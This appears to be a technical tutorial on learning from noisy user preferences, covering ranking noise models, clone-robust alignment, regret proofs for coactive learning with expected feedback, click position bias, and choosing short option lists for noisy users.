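Bounded noise models limit the user's error rate without specifying a formula for it. In *Linear Label Ranking with Bounded Noise*, Fotakis, Kalavasis and colleagues assume that the user reverses any given pair with probability at most η, where η is below 1/2. Within that limit, error rates can vary from pair to pair in any way, and can even rise with the gap between the two items.

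All three users in the table meet this condition. The smallest possible η is 0.269 for the Plackett–Luce and Mallows users and 0.308 for the random-answer user. For Plackett–Luce, η depends on the smallest utility gap, so if B's utility were 0.99, η would have to be at least 0.495. The number of rankings that Fotakis and colleagues' algorithm needs grows as 1/(1 − 2η)⁶, so moving η from 0.269 to 0.495 multiplies that number by about ten billion. Nearly all of those rankings are needed to separate two options whose utilities differ by 0.01, which hardly matters for regret. A bounded-noise guarantee is therefore more useful when it ignores pairs with very small gaps.

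An unrestricted distribution assigns any probability to each of the n! rankings. Since the probabilities must add up to 1, there are n! − 1 free parameters. That is 5 for three options, 119 for five and 3,628,799 for ten. As *The Entropy and Crossentropy of Generalized Mallows Models* (2025) notes, most datasets are far too small to estimate each probability separately. The other models need many fewer numbers:

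| Model | Do mistakes become rarer as the gap grows? | Free parameters for n options | For n = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bradley–Terry, Plackett–Luce | Yes | n − 1 | 9 |
| Thurstone, same noise for every option | Yes | n − 1 | 9 |
| Normal noise, separate for each option | Not always | 2n − 2 | 18 |
| Mallows | No, only with distance in the ranking | 1, plus the optimal ranking | 1, plus a ranking |
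| Random answers | No | 1, plus the optimal ranking | 1, plus a ranking |
| Bounded noise | Not necessarily | No fixed number, only the limit η | – |
| Unrestricted | Not necessarily | n! − 1 | 3,628,799 |

Plackett–Luce has n − 1 parameters because adding the same amount to every utility changes nothing, and the temperature only rescales the differences.

A more basic problem with an unrestricted distribution than its size is that nothing connects it to the utilities. Even if the system knew every probability exactly, it could not tell an honest user from one who consistently lies. It needs at least one assumption that links answers to utilities, such as bounded noise.

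### Which summaries are enough

A system rarely needs the whole distribution over rankings. It could keep only how often the user ranks each option first, or, for each pair of options, how often the user ranks one above the other. The pairwise summary takes n(n − 1)/2 numbers for n options, or 45 for ten. Whether either summary is enough depends on the goal and the model.

Under Plackett–Luce, first-place rates determine everything except the scale of the utilities. In the example, the ratio of the rates for A and B is 0.665/0.245 = 2.72, whose logarithm is 1, so their utilities differ by one temperature. First-place rates also identify the best option under Mallows and under random answers. But finding the full order from these rates can be slow. Alovisetti and colleagues compare users who give full rankings with users who name only a favorite, and prove that the number of answers needed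 from the second group depends on how often they name the least popular option. Our user names C only 9% of the time, so most answers give little information about C.

Pairwise win rates are enough for other goals. Under Bradley–Terry, each option's total number of wins contains all the information about the utilities, once we know how often the user compared each pair. Under Mallows, Procaccia and colleagues need only the pairwise counts to find the most likely optimal ranking, which is the one that disagrees with the fewest of the user's pairwise judgments. Finding it is NP-hard, so no known method does it in polynomial time for every case. If the noise is high enough, though, the option most likely to be best is the one with the most pairwise wins, which is easy to find by counting.

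With bounded noise alone, these shortcuts can fail. Both of the noisy users below reverse every pair at most 40% of the time:

| User's rankings | Most often first | Highest average win rate | Beats each other option most of the time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plackett–Luce, τ = 0.5 | A | A | A |
| ABC 30%, BAC 40%, CAB 30% | B | A | A |
| ABC 60%, BCA 40% | A | B | A |

A system that always presented the option most often ranked first would have a regret of 0.5 per round with the user in the second row. The user in the last row prefers A to B 60% of the time, but B has a higher average win rate (known in voting theory as the Borda score) because it always beats C. Fitting a Bradley–Terry model does not help, because the fitted scores rank the options in the same order as their average win rates. *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (Halpern, Micha and colleagues, 2026) reviews a proof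 that this holds with unlimited data and a separate score for each option, even when the user's choices do not fit the model. Under bounded noise, the user gets every pair right more often than wrong, so the reliable test for the best option is whether it beats each other option in more than half of their comparisons.

Pairwise win rates do not determine how often each option is ranked first. A user who answers ABC half the time and CBA half the time has a 50% win rate on every pair, and so does a user who ranks completely at random. But the first user never puts B first, while the random user does so a third of the time. A model is calibrated if its predicted probabilities match actual frequencies. Thies, Bengs and colleagues (2026) prove in *Calibrated Preference Learning* that a model calibrated for full rankings is also calibrated for smaller groups of options and for the top places,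 but that neither of these two kinds of calibration implies the other.

Splitting a ranking into pairs also loses information if the system treats the pairs as independent, because this discards the ranking's joint structure (Katkuri, Kawada and Wachs, 2026, *Beyond Pairwise Feedback*). For our Plackett–Luce user, independent pairs would form a cycle 12.7% of the time, though a ranking cannot contain one.

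### Near-duplicate options

Plackett–Luce assumes independence of irrelevant alternatives, which means the relative chance of choosing A or B does not depend on what else is available. In the example, the user chooses A 2.72 times as often as B whether or not C is available. Luce made this property the basis of his 1959 theory of choice, and the Plackett–Luce formula applies it at every step of the ranking.

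Debreu objected to Luce's rule the following year. As Blavatskyy (2023) recounts in *Debreu's choice model*, adding a red bus to a choice between a car and a blue bus should draw passengers only from the blue bus, but under Luce's rule it also makes travelers less likely to take the car.

The same thing happens if we add a reworded copy of answer B to the example. The model now puts A first 53.4% of the time, down from 66.5%. With three versions of B, one of them comes first 49.3% of the time and A 44.7%. A real user who prefers A's content to B's would have little reason to change their mind because there are more wordings of B.

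The model also goes wrong when a system uses it to learn from a real user's choices. *RLHF and IIA* (Xu, Dong and colleagues, 2023) considers two equivalent messages that 60% of people want and a different message that the other 40% want. When all three are offered together, people split evenly between the duplicates, so they choose the three messages 30%, 30% and 40% of the time. A model that assumes independence of irrelevant alternatives then gives the highest utility to the message that only 40% want. If each question offers only one message of each kind, the rates are 60% and 40%, and the model ranks them correctly.

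Xu and colleagues reproduced the failure with a trained scoring model. They used GPT-4 to simulate people choosing between GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 answers, and the simulated people chose a GPT-4 answer about 70% of the time. The scoring model matched these choices in about 70% of test cases when trained on pairs, but in fewer than half when trained on sets of one GPT-3.5 answer and three similar GPT-4 answers.

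Pairwise comparisons avoid this kind of vote splitting, but duplicate options can still affect the result by changing average win rates. Suppose a user ranks three options ABC 60% of the time, BCA 30% and CAB 10%. A has an average win rate of 65% and B has 60%. Adding a copy of C lowers A's average to 63.3% and raises B's to 70%, because B beats C more often than A does. A Bradley–Terry model fitted to these comparisons would then switch its top choice from A to B, although the user's opinion of A and B has not changed. If the user's answers followed the Bradley–Terry model, adding copies would not change the order.

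*Clone-Robust AI Alignment* (2025) requires that adding a near-copy of an option leave all the learned utilities almost unchanged, which is stricter than requiring only that the winner stay the same. The usual fitting method does not meet this standard. Halpern and colleagues describe a remedy that gives less weight to options with many close neighbors. How well this works depends on the measure of similarity, which the designer has to choose.

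The Mallows model does not assume independence of irrelevant alternatives. In the example, the user puts A first 7.4 times as often as C when all three options are available, but only 2.7 times as often when B is removed. The model does not solve the problem of duplicates, because it still assumes that the user has a correct order for two equivalent wordings and reproduces it 73.1% of the time.

### What the randomness may stand for

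The same probabilities can have different causes. A distracted user who clicks without reading resembles the random-answer model, since the chance of a slip does not depend on how much the options differ in value. A user who reads carefully but cannot judge the options exactly is closer to a random utility model, where most mistakes occur between options of similar value.

Mood is different because the user's utilities may change. Someone who normally prefers detailed answers might want a short one today, and choosing the short one is not a mistake. A model with fixed utilities treats that choice as a mistake and measures regret against what the user wants on average. Moods can also last for many rounds, so asking again does not help as it does with independent errors, because every answer comes from the same mood.

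Rankings can also vary because they come from different people. Mao and colleagues use 5,000 rankings of ten kinds of sushi, each from a different customer, and much of the variation comes from differences in taste. They also study people ranking pictures by the number of dots. This task has a correct order, so the variation comes from errors in perception. The same kind of random utility model fits both datasets.

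We cannot tell these explanations apart from choice frequencies alone. Xu and colleagues show that a group of people with fixed but different preferences can produce the same choice probabilities as one noisy person. In our example, one user with utilities 1, 0.5 and 0 might put A first 66.5% of the time, or 66.5% of a group might always put A first. Presenting A causes no regret for the single user but leaves 33.5% of the group without their favorite answer.

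## From improvement every time to improvement on average

A user whose rankings follow the Plackett–Luce model sometimes puts the worst option first, so that user is not strictly α-informative for any α above 0. The slack in the regret bound accounts for the bad answers, but when the answers are random, the slack differs from run to run. Shivaswamy and Joachims therefore also consider users who improve the proposal only on average. Nearly the same proof then bounds expected regret without any model of how the user errs.

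### The condition on average

In expected alpha-informative feedback, the average gain takes the place of the gain from a single answer:

E[U(xₜ, ȳₜ)] − U(xₜ, yₜ) = α · [U(xₜ, y∗ₜ) − U(xₜ, yₜ)] − ξ̄ₜ

Here E averages over the user's possible answers, given the current proposal, the context and everything that has happened so far. The mean slack ξ̄ₜ is the amount by which the average gain falls short of α times the regret. Like the slack of a single answer, it can be negative.

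Suppose the system in the running example presents B, and the user returns A 80% of the time and C 20% of the time. With α = 0.5, the required gain is 0.25:

| Answer to B | Probability | Gain | Slack |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 80% | 0.5 | −0.25 |
| C | 20% | −0.5 | 0.75 |
| Average | | 0.3 | −0.05 |

One answer in five violates the strict condition badly, but the average gain of 0.3 is more than enough.

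The condition depends on how much utility each answer gains or loses, not only on how often the user is right. If C's utility were −2 instead of 0, the same user would be right 80% of the time but lower utility by 0.1 on average. A user who loses 0.05 in 60% of answers and gains 0.5 in the rest is usually wrong but improves the proposal by 0.17 on average.

### The proof, averaged over the answers

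The deterministic proof bounds the length of the weight vector, shows that its product with w∗ equals the sum of the user's gains, and combines the two facts. We can now repeat these steps for random answers.

The first step needs no change. No answer, good or bad, can score higher than the proposal under the current weights, so their squared length still grows by at most 4R² per round in every run. The final weights v therefore satisfy

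E[‖v‖²] ≤ 4R²T

By Jensen's inequality, the average of a length is at most the square root of the average squared length. For example, if a length is 0 in half the runs and 2 in the other half, its average is 1, while the square root of its average square is about 1.41. Hence E[‖v‖] ≤ 2R√T. Shivaswamy and Joachims use this argument, although it isn't necessary for the perceptron, because ‖v‖ ≤ 2R√T holds in every run. It is necessary for algorithms whose squared length is bounded only on average.

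In the second step, v · w∗ equals the sum of the gains in every run, so its average equals the sum of the average gains. We calculate each average gain in two stages, first over the answer in round t with the past held fixed, and then over all possible pasts. Once the past and the context are fixed, so is the proposal, because the perceptron makes no random choices. The regret of the round is then a fixed number, and the condition gives

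average gain in round t, given the past = α · (regret of round t) − ξ̄ₜ

This is the only line that depends on the user's reliability.

Finally, the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality gives v · w∗ ≤ ‖w∗‖ · ‖v‖ in every run. Averaging both sides, substituting the expression for the gains and dividing by αT, we get

E[REG(T)] ≤ (1/(αT)) · Σₜ E[ξ̄ₜ] + 2R‖w∗‖ / (α√T)

This is the deterministic bound with mean slack in place of slack. Shivaswamy and Joachims write the mean slack without the outer E. The E matters when the mean slack depends on the proposal, because the proposal depends on earlier random answers. We can then average over those earlier answers, as we do here, or use the largest value that ξ̄ₜ can take.

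The guarantee is the same whether a user closes 30% of the gap every time or 30% on average, but in the second case it holds only for the average across runs.

The 2015 article applies the same change to other versions of the algorithm, giving expected-regret bounds for the multiplicative update and for convex losses. With convex losses, slack still cannot cancel between rounds, but it can cancel between the possible answers within one round. The user in the table has a mean slack of −0.05, so they add nothing to the convex-loss bound even though 20% of their answers are wrong.

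### What the randomness may depend on

The system does not need to know the distribution of the answers, because the perceptron uses only the answers. The distribution can also depend on the proposal. For example, a user may correct a poor route carefully but tinker carelessly with a good one. Contexts can also depend on earlier rounds, as when a user rephrases a question after a bad result.

The proof requires only that the average condition hold in each round given the past, so the user's answers need not be independent across rounds. A user can be more careful after a mistake or make errors in streaks, as long as the average gain in each round is still large enough. Taking a majority vote over repeated questions, by contrast, requires roughly independent errors.

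The words "given the past" matter, for example, when a user's mood lasts for the whole run. With a probability of 80%, the mood is good and the user always returns A. Otherwise the mood is bad and the user always returns C. If the system breaks ties in favor of C, it presents C in round 1 and the average gain is 0.8, so the condition holds with α = 0.8 and no slack. From round 2 onward, the past reveals the mood. If it is bad, the user keeps returning C, the weights stay at zero, and the system presents C forever, with a regret of 1 and a slack of 0.8 per round. Averaged over both moods, the slack is 0.16, which adds 0.16/α = 0.2 to the bound. The long-run expected regret is also 0.2.

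### From the average run to nearly every run

To limit regret in nearly every run, we can compare the user's actual gains with the average gains given the past. Each difference is due to chance and has an average of zero whatever happened before. The running total of such differences is called a martingale.

Utilities lie between −R‖w∗‖ and R‖w∗‖, so the gain in a given round can vary over a range of at most 2R‖w∗‖. The Azuma–Hoeffding inequality, a standard result about martingales with bounded steps, then limits the total bad luck. With probability at least 1 − δ, the average gains exceed the actual gains by no more than R‖w∗‖√(2T ln(1/δ)) in total. The actual gains add up to at most 2R‖w∗‖√T in every run. Combining these limits gives, with probability at least 1 − δ,

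REG(T) ≤ (1/(αT)) · Σₜ ξ̄ₜ + [2 + √(2 ln(1/δ))] · R‖w∗‖ / (α√T)

For R = ‖w∗‖ = 1, α = 0.5, no slack and 10,000 rounds, the bounds are:

| Guarantee | Bound on average regret |
|---|---|
| On average over runs | 0.040 |
| In at least 95% of runs | 0.089 |
| In at least 99% of runs | 0.101 |
| In at least 99.9% of runs | 0.114 |

Moving from the average to 95% of runs more than doubles the bound, but demanding much more certainty after that adds little.

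The slack here is specific to each run, so this version protects against unlucky answers but not against a lasting bad mood. In the example above, runs where the user is in a bad mood have a slack of 0.8 in every round, and the bound correctly allows a regret of 1.

### How much occasional errors slow learning

When the loss from a mistake is proportional to the remaining gap, noise lowers α and leaves no slack. Suppose a user normally closes half the gap, but errs 20% of the time and loses half the gap with each error. The average answer closes

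0.8 × 0.5 − 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.3

of the gap. This is the user's effective alpha. The bound is proportional to 1/(α√T), so reaching the same bound takes (0.5/0.3)² = 2.8 times as many rounds. With R = ‖w∗‖ = 1, the bound after 10,000 rounds rises from 0.04 to 0.067, and getting back to 0.04 takes about 27,800 rounds.

In general, if a user errs with probability p and each error loses a fraction λ of the gap, the effective alpha is (1 − p)α − pλ. With α = λ = 0.5, the cost rises slowly at first and then steeply:

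| Error rate | Effective alpha | Rounds needed for the same bound |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.5 | 1 × |
| 10% | 0.4 | 1.6 × |
| 20% | 0.3 | 2.8 × |
| 30% | 0.2 | 6.3 × |
| 40% | 0.1 | 25 × |
| 50% | 0 | no guarantee |

The 50% limit applies only because a right answer raises utility by as much as a wrong answer lowers it. If each error lost twice the gap, the guarantee would disappear at an error rate of 20%.

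The calculation also assumes that errors do no harm once the system presents the best option, since the gap is then zero. This is plausible for an editor who changes only faulty sentences and sometimes makes them worse, but less so for someone who can damage a good draft. If each error instead lowers utility by 0.05 regardless of the proposal, the right answers give an alpha of 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.4 and the errors add a mean slack of 0.2 × 0.05 = 0.01. The bound then never falls below 0.01/0.4 = 0.025.

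Experiments with language models show how much the size of the errors matters. In *Coactive Learning for Large Language Models using Implicit User Feedback*, Tucker, Brantley and colleagues (2024) trained models on edited drafts and extended the theory beyond linear utilities. Their bound has the same slack term, but replaces 2R‖w∗‖√T with the total loss of whatever algorithm learns to compare two responses. The system presents its top-scoring response, so its model never scores the user's edit above the draft, and the loss on that pair is exactly the user's gain. The perceptron proof limits the total loss for linear utilities, but Tucker and colleagues have no comparable limit for a large neural network. Their theorem therefore guarantees low regret only if the network learns the comparisons well.

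They simulated the user with a separately trained expert model. This user took five samples from the expert and returned one that was better than the draft. If none was better, the noisy version of the user returned the best of the five. Better drafts were harder to beat, so as the drafts improved, the share of wrong answers rose to over 35% for summaries of Reddit posts and over 45% for the helpful assistant. Both models kept improving. GPT-4, as the judge, preferred the trained summarizer to the original model in 67.3% of cases with noisy feedback and 67.4% without the wrong answers. For the assistant, the rates were 58.9% and 58.8%.

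The noisy user's wrong answers were still the best of five attempts, so they probably lost little utility. In another experiment, with a smaller model, Tucker and colleagues deliberately added errors until about 40% of answers were wrong. The simulated user again normally returned the best response that was worse than the draft. These results show that frequent small errors can be harmless, but they are weak evidence about users who sometimes ruin a good draft.

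### Corrections to robot movements

*Learning Preferences for Manipulation Tasks from Online Coactive Feedback* applies the average condition to the paths of robot arms, which people find hard to demonstrate perfectly. Its trajectory preference perceptron scores a path by two groups of features. One describes how the held object relates to nearby objects, such as water passing close to a laptop, and the other describes how the arm and the held object move. The algorithm uses the same update as the preference perceptron, and the paper proves the same expected-regret bound, where R is the maximum length of the combined feature vector.

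Users could give feedback in two main ways. They could watch several paths in order of predicted score and click the first one that was better than the top path, or they could correct a point on the path, in some cases by moving the robot's arm. Clicking suits the proof because the robot presents the highest-scoring path from a sampled set, so no path the user clicks from that set can score higher. A path corrected by hand may lie outside the set and score higher, which can invalidate the proof, as it does in route planning.

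The experiments compared the trajectory preference perceptron with an algorithm that treats every correction as the best possible path. Each algorithm's score was the expert rating of the robot's top-ranked path divided by the highest rating available. Averaged over 20 rounds of feedback, the perceptron scored 0.89 on grocery-checkout tasks and 0.85 on household tasks, while the other algorithm scored 0.45 and 0.54. The other algorithm did much worse because treating improvements as optima led it to accumulate contradictory examples.

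In a small study, five students each trained the grocery robot on ten tasks. They took about five and a half minutes per task and stopped when they were satisfied with the top path. Across this study and a smaller one with the household robot, users gave about three clicks and two corrections per task. The ratings do not measure regret or how much slack the answers contained.

### When the system reproduces the user's mistakes

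Mean slack that never goes away has a more serious effect than a low alpha. Consider the Plackett–Luce user with temperature 0.5, who forms a new ranking of A, B and C in every round and returns the top item regardless of what the system presents. The probabilities of A, B and C are again 0.665, 0.245 and 0.090. The average utility of the answer is 0.788, which is 0.212 below that of A. With α = 1, the mean slack equals this shortfall for every proposal:

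| Presented | Regret | Average gain | Mean slack |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | −0.212 | 0.212 |
| B | 0.5 | 0.288 | 0.212 |
| C | 1 | 0.788 | 0.212 |

Here R = 1 and ‖w∗‖ = √1.25 = 1.118, so the bound is 0.212 + 2.24/√T. After 10,000 rounds it is about 0.235, and it never goes below 0.212.

The perceptron's actual regret also tends to 0.212, so a better proof could not remove this term. To see why, recall that each answer has its own feature. The final weight of A is the number of times the user returned A minus the number of times the system presented A. No single weight can be larger than the length of the whole vector, which is at most 2√T. Dividing by T gives

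|share of rounds in which the user returned A − share in which the system presented A| ≤ 2/√T

and the same holds for B and C. After 10,000 rounds, the shares differ by at most 0.02. In the long run the user's shares approach the probabilities above, so the system presents A, B and C at those rates. Its average regret therefore tends to

0.245 × 0.5 + 0.090 × 1 = 0.212

If ties go to C, the system presents C in round 1 and, in every later round, whatever the user returned last. For example, if the user first returns A, A's weight becomes 1 and C's becomes −1, so the system presents A next. If the user then returns B, the update takes one point from A and adds one to B, so the system presents B. If the user instead returns C, all the weights go back to zero and the tie goes to C. The expected regret is exactly 0.212 in every round after the first. The user returns A in about two rounds out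 of three, but the perceptron never uses this, because each new answer cancels the previous one.

A smaller α does not help. At these rates, the average gain is zero, so the average slack is α × 0.212, and dividing it by α gives 0.212 again.

The matching of shares is a special case of a more general result. With any features, v is the sum of the features of the user's answers minus the sum of the features of the proposals. Since its length is at most 2R√T, the averages of the two sets of features differ by at most 2R/√T. Multiplying by w∗ gives

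|average utility of the answers − average utility of the proposals| ≤ 2R‖w∗‖/√T

This holds in every run and for every user. The system's regret approaches the regret of the user's own answers, from above or from below. If the user always improves the proposal by a fixed fraction of the gap, both regrets go to zero. If the user's answers remain imperfect even when the proposals are good, the system remains imperfect too.

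When the user's answers may be suboptimal, *Online Inverse Linear Optimization* uses them as the benchmark. The paper points out that no useful guarantee against the best options is possible for arbitrary answers. For instance, if every answer has the feature vector zero, the system learns nothing about w∗.

The paper's algorithm limits the proposals' total shortfall from the answers to order d log T + √(D · d log T), where d is again the number of features and D is the answers' total shortfall from the best options. This is much better than √T when mistakes are rare. For our Plackett–Luce user, however, D is 0.212T in expectation, so the bound is of order √(T · d log T), which grows no more slowly with T than the perceptron's. Proposals that matched the user's answers perfectly would still have an average regret of 0.212.

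### Choosing from a set that the system shows

The system has more control when it decides which options the user compares. Dragone, Teso and Passerini (2017), in *Constructive Preference Elicitation over Hybrid Combinatorial Spaces*, propose the Choice Perceptron for products with many parts, such as computers or travel plans. In each round, the algorithm shows k options and the user picks one. It then subtracts the average features of the other options from those of the chosen one, multiplies the difference by a step size η, and adds the result to the weights.

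They assume that the user is "reasonable", which means that the user is more likely to pick an option with higher utility than one with lower utility. The Plackett–Luce, Bradley–Terry and standard Thurstone models all satisfy this, but the assumption does not require any particular formula. It implies that the average gain from an update is never negative. This gain is

k/(k − 1) · (average utility of the user's pick − average utility of the options shown)

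and the bracket cannot be negative if the better options have the higher probabilities. When the system shows all three answers to our Plackett–Luce user, the gain is 1.5 × (0.788 − 0.5) = 0.431. It is 0.231 for the pair A and B, 0.762 for A and C, and 0.231 for B and C.

Dragone and colleagues define α by comparing this gain with the regret of the worst option shown. Their bound limits the expected regret of the best option shown:

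E[REG(T)] ≤ √(2β/η + 4R²) · ‖w∗‖ / (α√T) + 2R‖w∗‖M / T

M is the number of rounds in which the expected gain is zero, for example because all the options shown have the same utility. β is an upper limit on how much the chosen option outscores the others on average, under the current weights. The preference perceptron needs no such term because the user's answer never scores higher than its proposal. Here the user can pick the option that already has the highest score, which makes the weights grow faster. The squared length of the weight vector is bounded only on average, so this proof requires Jensen's inequality.

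The bound has no term for user noise that persists as T grows. Errors reduce α, but the regret still goes to zero if M stays small compared with T and β stays bounded. In the running example, however, β does not stay bounded if the system shows A and B in every round with η = 1. The user picks A 73.1% of the time, so the score gap between A and B keeps growing, and β has to be at least about 0.21T for large T. This growth cancels the √T in the denominator, and the bound stays above 1.5, although no option in the example has a regret above 1. The actual regret is zero because A is always among the options shown.

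Choosing other pairs does not solve this. Every set of different answers has an average gain of at least 0.231, so the product v · w∗ grows in proportion to T, and β must grow with it. The 1/√T rate therefore depends on finding options that differ in their features but have nearly equal scores. Dragone and colleagues try to find such options with a selection method that always includes the top-scoring option and looks for others far from it in features but close in score. This is easier with thousands of possible products than with three fixed answers, but they support the method with a heuristic argument and do not prove that β stays bounded.

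Their experiments used simulated Plackett–Luce users with a temperature of 1. In the first two, the hidden weights were as high as 100 for some users. At that temperature, a user picks the worse of two options whose utilities differ by 10 about once in 22,000 choices, so these users were probably close to deterministic. The travel-planning test used much smaller weights and 127 features, so noise mattered more. Regret over 100 rounds was considerably lower with three options than with two. Four options did better still for about 40 rounds and then did worse, possibly because the search for good sets had a time limit.

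Measuring regret by the best option shown also leaves out part of the utility that users lose because of noise. When the system always shows A and B, the user still loses an average of 0.134 utility per round by sometimes picking B.

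## Why learning can stall at the user's own error rate, and what to show instead

A noisy user's mistakes matter most when the system is already doing well. Good answers can outweigh bad ones while proposals are poor and leave plenty of room for improvement, but once the system presents the best option, the user can only keep it or make it worse. A system that always presents the option it currently ranks highest may therefore stop improving at a level set by the user's mistakes among the best options, and it can sometimes do better by presenting something else.

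### No room for improvement at the top

When the system presents the best option y∗, the regret is zero, so the expected alpha-informative condition requires an average gain of zero for every α. The mean slack is then the utility that the user's answer loses on average:

ξ̄ₜ = U(xₜ, y∗ₜ) − E[U(xₜ, ȳₜ)]

This is positive whenever the user sometimes returns a worse option. Choosing a smaller α does not reduce it, and the regret bound divides it by α.

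A user has no slack only if they make no costly mistakes when the answer shown is already close to the best. Shivaswamy and Joachims simulated such a user by mixing a good answer with five random ones. They kept the random answers rare enough that the user's answer, on average, still closed half the gap to the best answer. Regret went to zero and, after many rounds, was close to the regret with a deterministic user.

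The running example shows how demanding this is. Suppose the user normally returns A but sometimes picks A, B or C at random. With α = 0.5 and no slack, the largest permitted share of random answers is:

| Presented | Random answers permitted |
|---|---|
| C | 100% |
| B | 50% |
| A | 0% |

A user who checks before changing the proposal abandons the best option less often, but that alone may not lower the regret. Suppose the user compares the proposal with one of the other two options, chosen at random, and switches if that option looks better, with Bradley–Terry errors at temperature 0.5. When the proposal is A, the best option, this user abandons it in 19.4% of rounds, compared with 33.5% for a Plackett–Luce user who ignores the proposal. But when the proposal is B, the careful user corrects it to A in only 36.6% of rounds, compared with 66.5% for the Plackett–Luce user.

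The perceptron settles where the user switches from A to B as often as from B to A. The user is 2.72 times as likely to switch to A when the system presents B as to switch to B when it presents A. The system therefore presents A 2.72 times as often as B, and its average regret tends to 0.212, the same as when it matched the user's choice frequencies.

### Evidence from clicks and noisy labels

In the search study of 16 students, improvements outnumbered mistakes by about six to one. But the students saw either Google's own list or a version with the top two results swapped or the top ten reversed, so the study does not show how reliable clicks would be on a nearly perfect list. The inferred rankings also included pages that students found by rephrasing their queries, which made the first list easier to improve.

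Shivaswamy and Joachims then simulated noisy users on two larger datasets. For web search, they used Yahoo data in which people had rated the relevance of pages from 0 to 4. The simulated user looked at the first 10 or 25 results and moved the five highest-rated ones to the top. They measured regret with the linear utility that best fitted all the ratings, so the user made a mistake whenever the ratings and the fitted utility disagreed about which of two pages was better. Average regret did not converge to zero.

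Regret was slightly higher when the user looked at 25 results instead of 10. A longer search gives the user more chances to find a good page, but also more chances to find a bad one with a mistakenly high rating.

The movie experiment used the MovieLens dataset, which has a million ratings of about 3,900 films. The noisy user judged films by whole-star ratings, so films with estimated scores of 3.6 and 4.4 could both count as 4. Regret was higher than with users who knew the exact utilities. In both datasets, the ratings determined the user's mistakes in advance, so repeating a question would not have averaged them out.

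Keeping all the old answers did not solve the problem either. Shivaswamy and Joachims tested a ranking support vector machine, a standard method for learning from ordered pairs, and retrained it on all past answers whenever the data had grown by 10%. With noisy feedback, it had higher regret than the perceptron for most of the run on both datasets.

### Position bias and perturbed rankings

Clicks also have a position bias, because people look at and click the top results more often regardless of quality. *Stable Coactive Learning via Perturbation* (Raman, Joachims and colleagues, 2013) showed that earlier coactive algorithms can be unstable and ineffective when bias and noise are significant. The paper's algorithm stabilizes learning by slightly perturbing the rankings it shows users. The paper proves bounds on the algorithm's average regret and reports that it substantially outperformed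 existing methods on benchmarks and in a user study on a live search engine.

An example with two pages shows how a ranking can become unstable and why perturbing it can help. Page A is better than page B. Half the time, the user clicks the top page without reading further. Otherwise they read both, then click A 70% of the time and B 30%. The system treats a click on the lower page as a request to swap the two, while a click on the top page changes nothing.

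When A is on top, the user clicks A in 85% of rounds and B in 15%. When B is on top, the user clicks A in 35% of rounds. The perceptron changes the score difference only when the user clicks the lower item, so clicks on A while it is on top don't count in its favor. Each change is one step, so a single wrong click can undo the correct order. In the long run, the perceptron shows A first only 70% of the time.

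Counting clicks on the top page could reinforce a wrong initial order, because B also gets most of the clicks (65%) when it is on top.

Suppose the system instead shows the two pages in random order and gives a page one point whenever the user clicks it in the lower position. A gains a point in 17.5% of rounds and B in 7.5%. After 1,000 rounds, A leads by about 100 points, with a standard deviation of about 15, so one wrong click no longer matters.

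The FairPairs method in *Minimally Invasive Randomization for Collecting Unbiased Preferences from Clickthrough Logs* applies this idea to a full page of search results. It groups neighboring results into pairs and flips each pair with 50% probability, so no result moves by more than one position. It uses clicks on the lower result of each pair. People usually read from top to bottom, so someone who clicks the lower result has probably seen both, while someone who clicks the upper one may not have.

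Swapping less often shows fewer users the wrong order, but it can bring the instability back. If the system in the two-page example reverses its preferred order only 10% of the time, A gains a point in 3.5% of rounds and B in 13.5% while A is the favorite, so A's lead shrinks. With this way of counting, A's lead grows only if the swap rate exceeds 30%, the error rate of users who read both pages.

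The system can swap less often if it gives more weight to clicks from rare displays. With a swap rate of 10%, a click on A below B counts as 1/0.1 = 10 points, while a click on B below A counts as 1/0.9 = 1.11 points. A's lead then grows by an average of 0.35 − 0.15 = 0.2 points per round, and once the order has settled, 90% of users see A first. But a few heavily weighted clicks make the estimate less steady.

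*Unbiased Learning-to-Rank with Biased Feedback* (2016) uses a related correction, inverse propensity scoring, to account for the lower chance that users look at results further down. It estimates these chances by randomly moving results from different positions to the top. *BubbleRank* (2018) starts with an existing list and gradually swaps less attractive results with more attractive ones below them. Its regret bound is higher if the initial list is worse. Its safety guarantee limits, with high probability, the number of wrongly ordered pairs in the lists it shows.

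Perturbing the list changes the perceptron's regret proof in two places. Slack now measures how far the user's answer falls short of the required improvement on the displayed list, so a deliberate swap gives the user something to correct. But the displayed list no longer has the highest score, so the weights can grow faster, as in the Choice Perceptron. If the answer's score exceeds that of the displayed list by at most Δ on average, the squared length of the weights grows by at most 4R² + 2Δ per round. The bound becomes

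E[REG(T)] ≤ (1/(αT)) · Σₜ E[ξ̄ₜ] + ‖w∗‖√(4R² + 2Δ) / (α√T)

When R = 1, a Δ of 6 doubles the second term. The system can keep Δ small by swapping only pages with similar scores. If it always shows the two pages in random order, Δ grows as A's lead grows, and the regret bound for the displayed lists does not go to zero. Their actual regret does not go to zero either, because half the users still see the wrong order after the system has learned the right one.

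### Choosing a short list for a noisy user

When the user makes the final choice, the system can make mistakes less likely by leaving out options that the user tends to confuse with the best one. *Human-AI Collaboration with Misaligned Preferences* (Song, Shahkar and colleagues, 2025) gives an example with three routes, where only the best has any value to a driver called Alice. Alice picks it from the full list 90% of the time and the second-best otherwise. If the map shows only the best and worst routes, Alice always picks the best one.

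An assistant that orders the routes as Alice does would show the best two, and Alice would still be wrong 10% of the time. Song and colleagues prove a general version for Plackett–Luce and Mallows users, among others. If only the best option has value, the most helpful assistant ranks it first and the others from worst to second best, then shows the top few.

They also consider a user who values four options at 100, 2, 1 and 1, and whose rankings follow the Mallows model with q = 1/e. An assistant that most often shows the first and third options helps this user more than one that most often shows the first and second. Working out the user's choices from fixed lists gives:

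| Options shown | Chance of picking the best | Average value of the pick |
|---|---|---|
| All four | 64.4% | 65.0 |
| First and second | 73.1% | 73.6 |
| First and third | 84.4% | 84.6 |
| First and fourth | 91.7% | 91.8 |

Weak alternatives are less useful when the second-best option is also good. If its value in this example were above about 43, it would be better to show it beside the best option than to show the third, because the user's mistakes, though more frequent, would each lose less value. For a Plackett–Luce user, the worst option to show beside the best is one whose utility is lower by about 1.28 times the temperature, or 0.64 in the running example. The user rarely picks an option much worse than that, and loses little by picking one much closer to the best.

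A system that was certain of the best option could show it alone. A short list is more useful when the system is unsure or serves people with different preferences. Song and colleagues prove that a fixed list can always achieve the highest total utility across such a group, but that list may leave a minority worse off than if they had chosen from all the options. Sometimes the list must vary at random for everyone to benefit.

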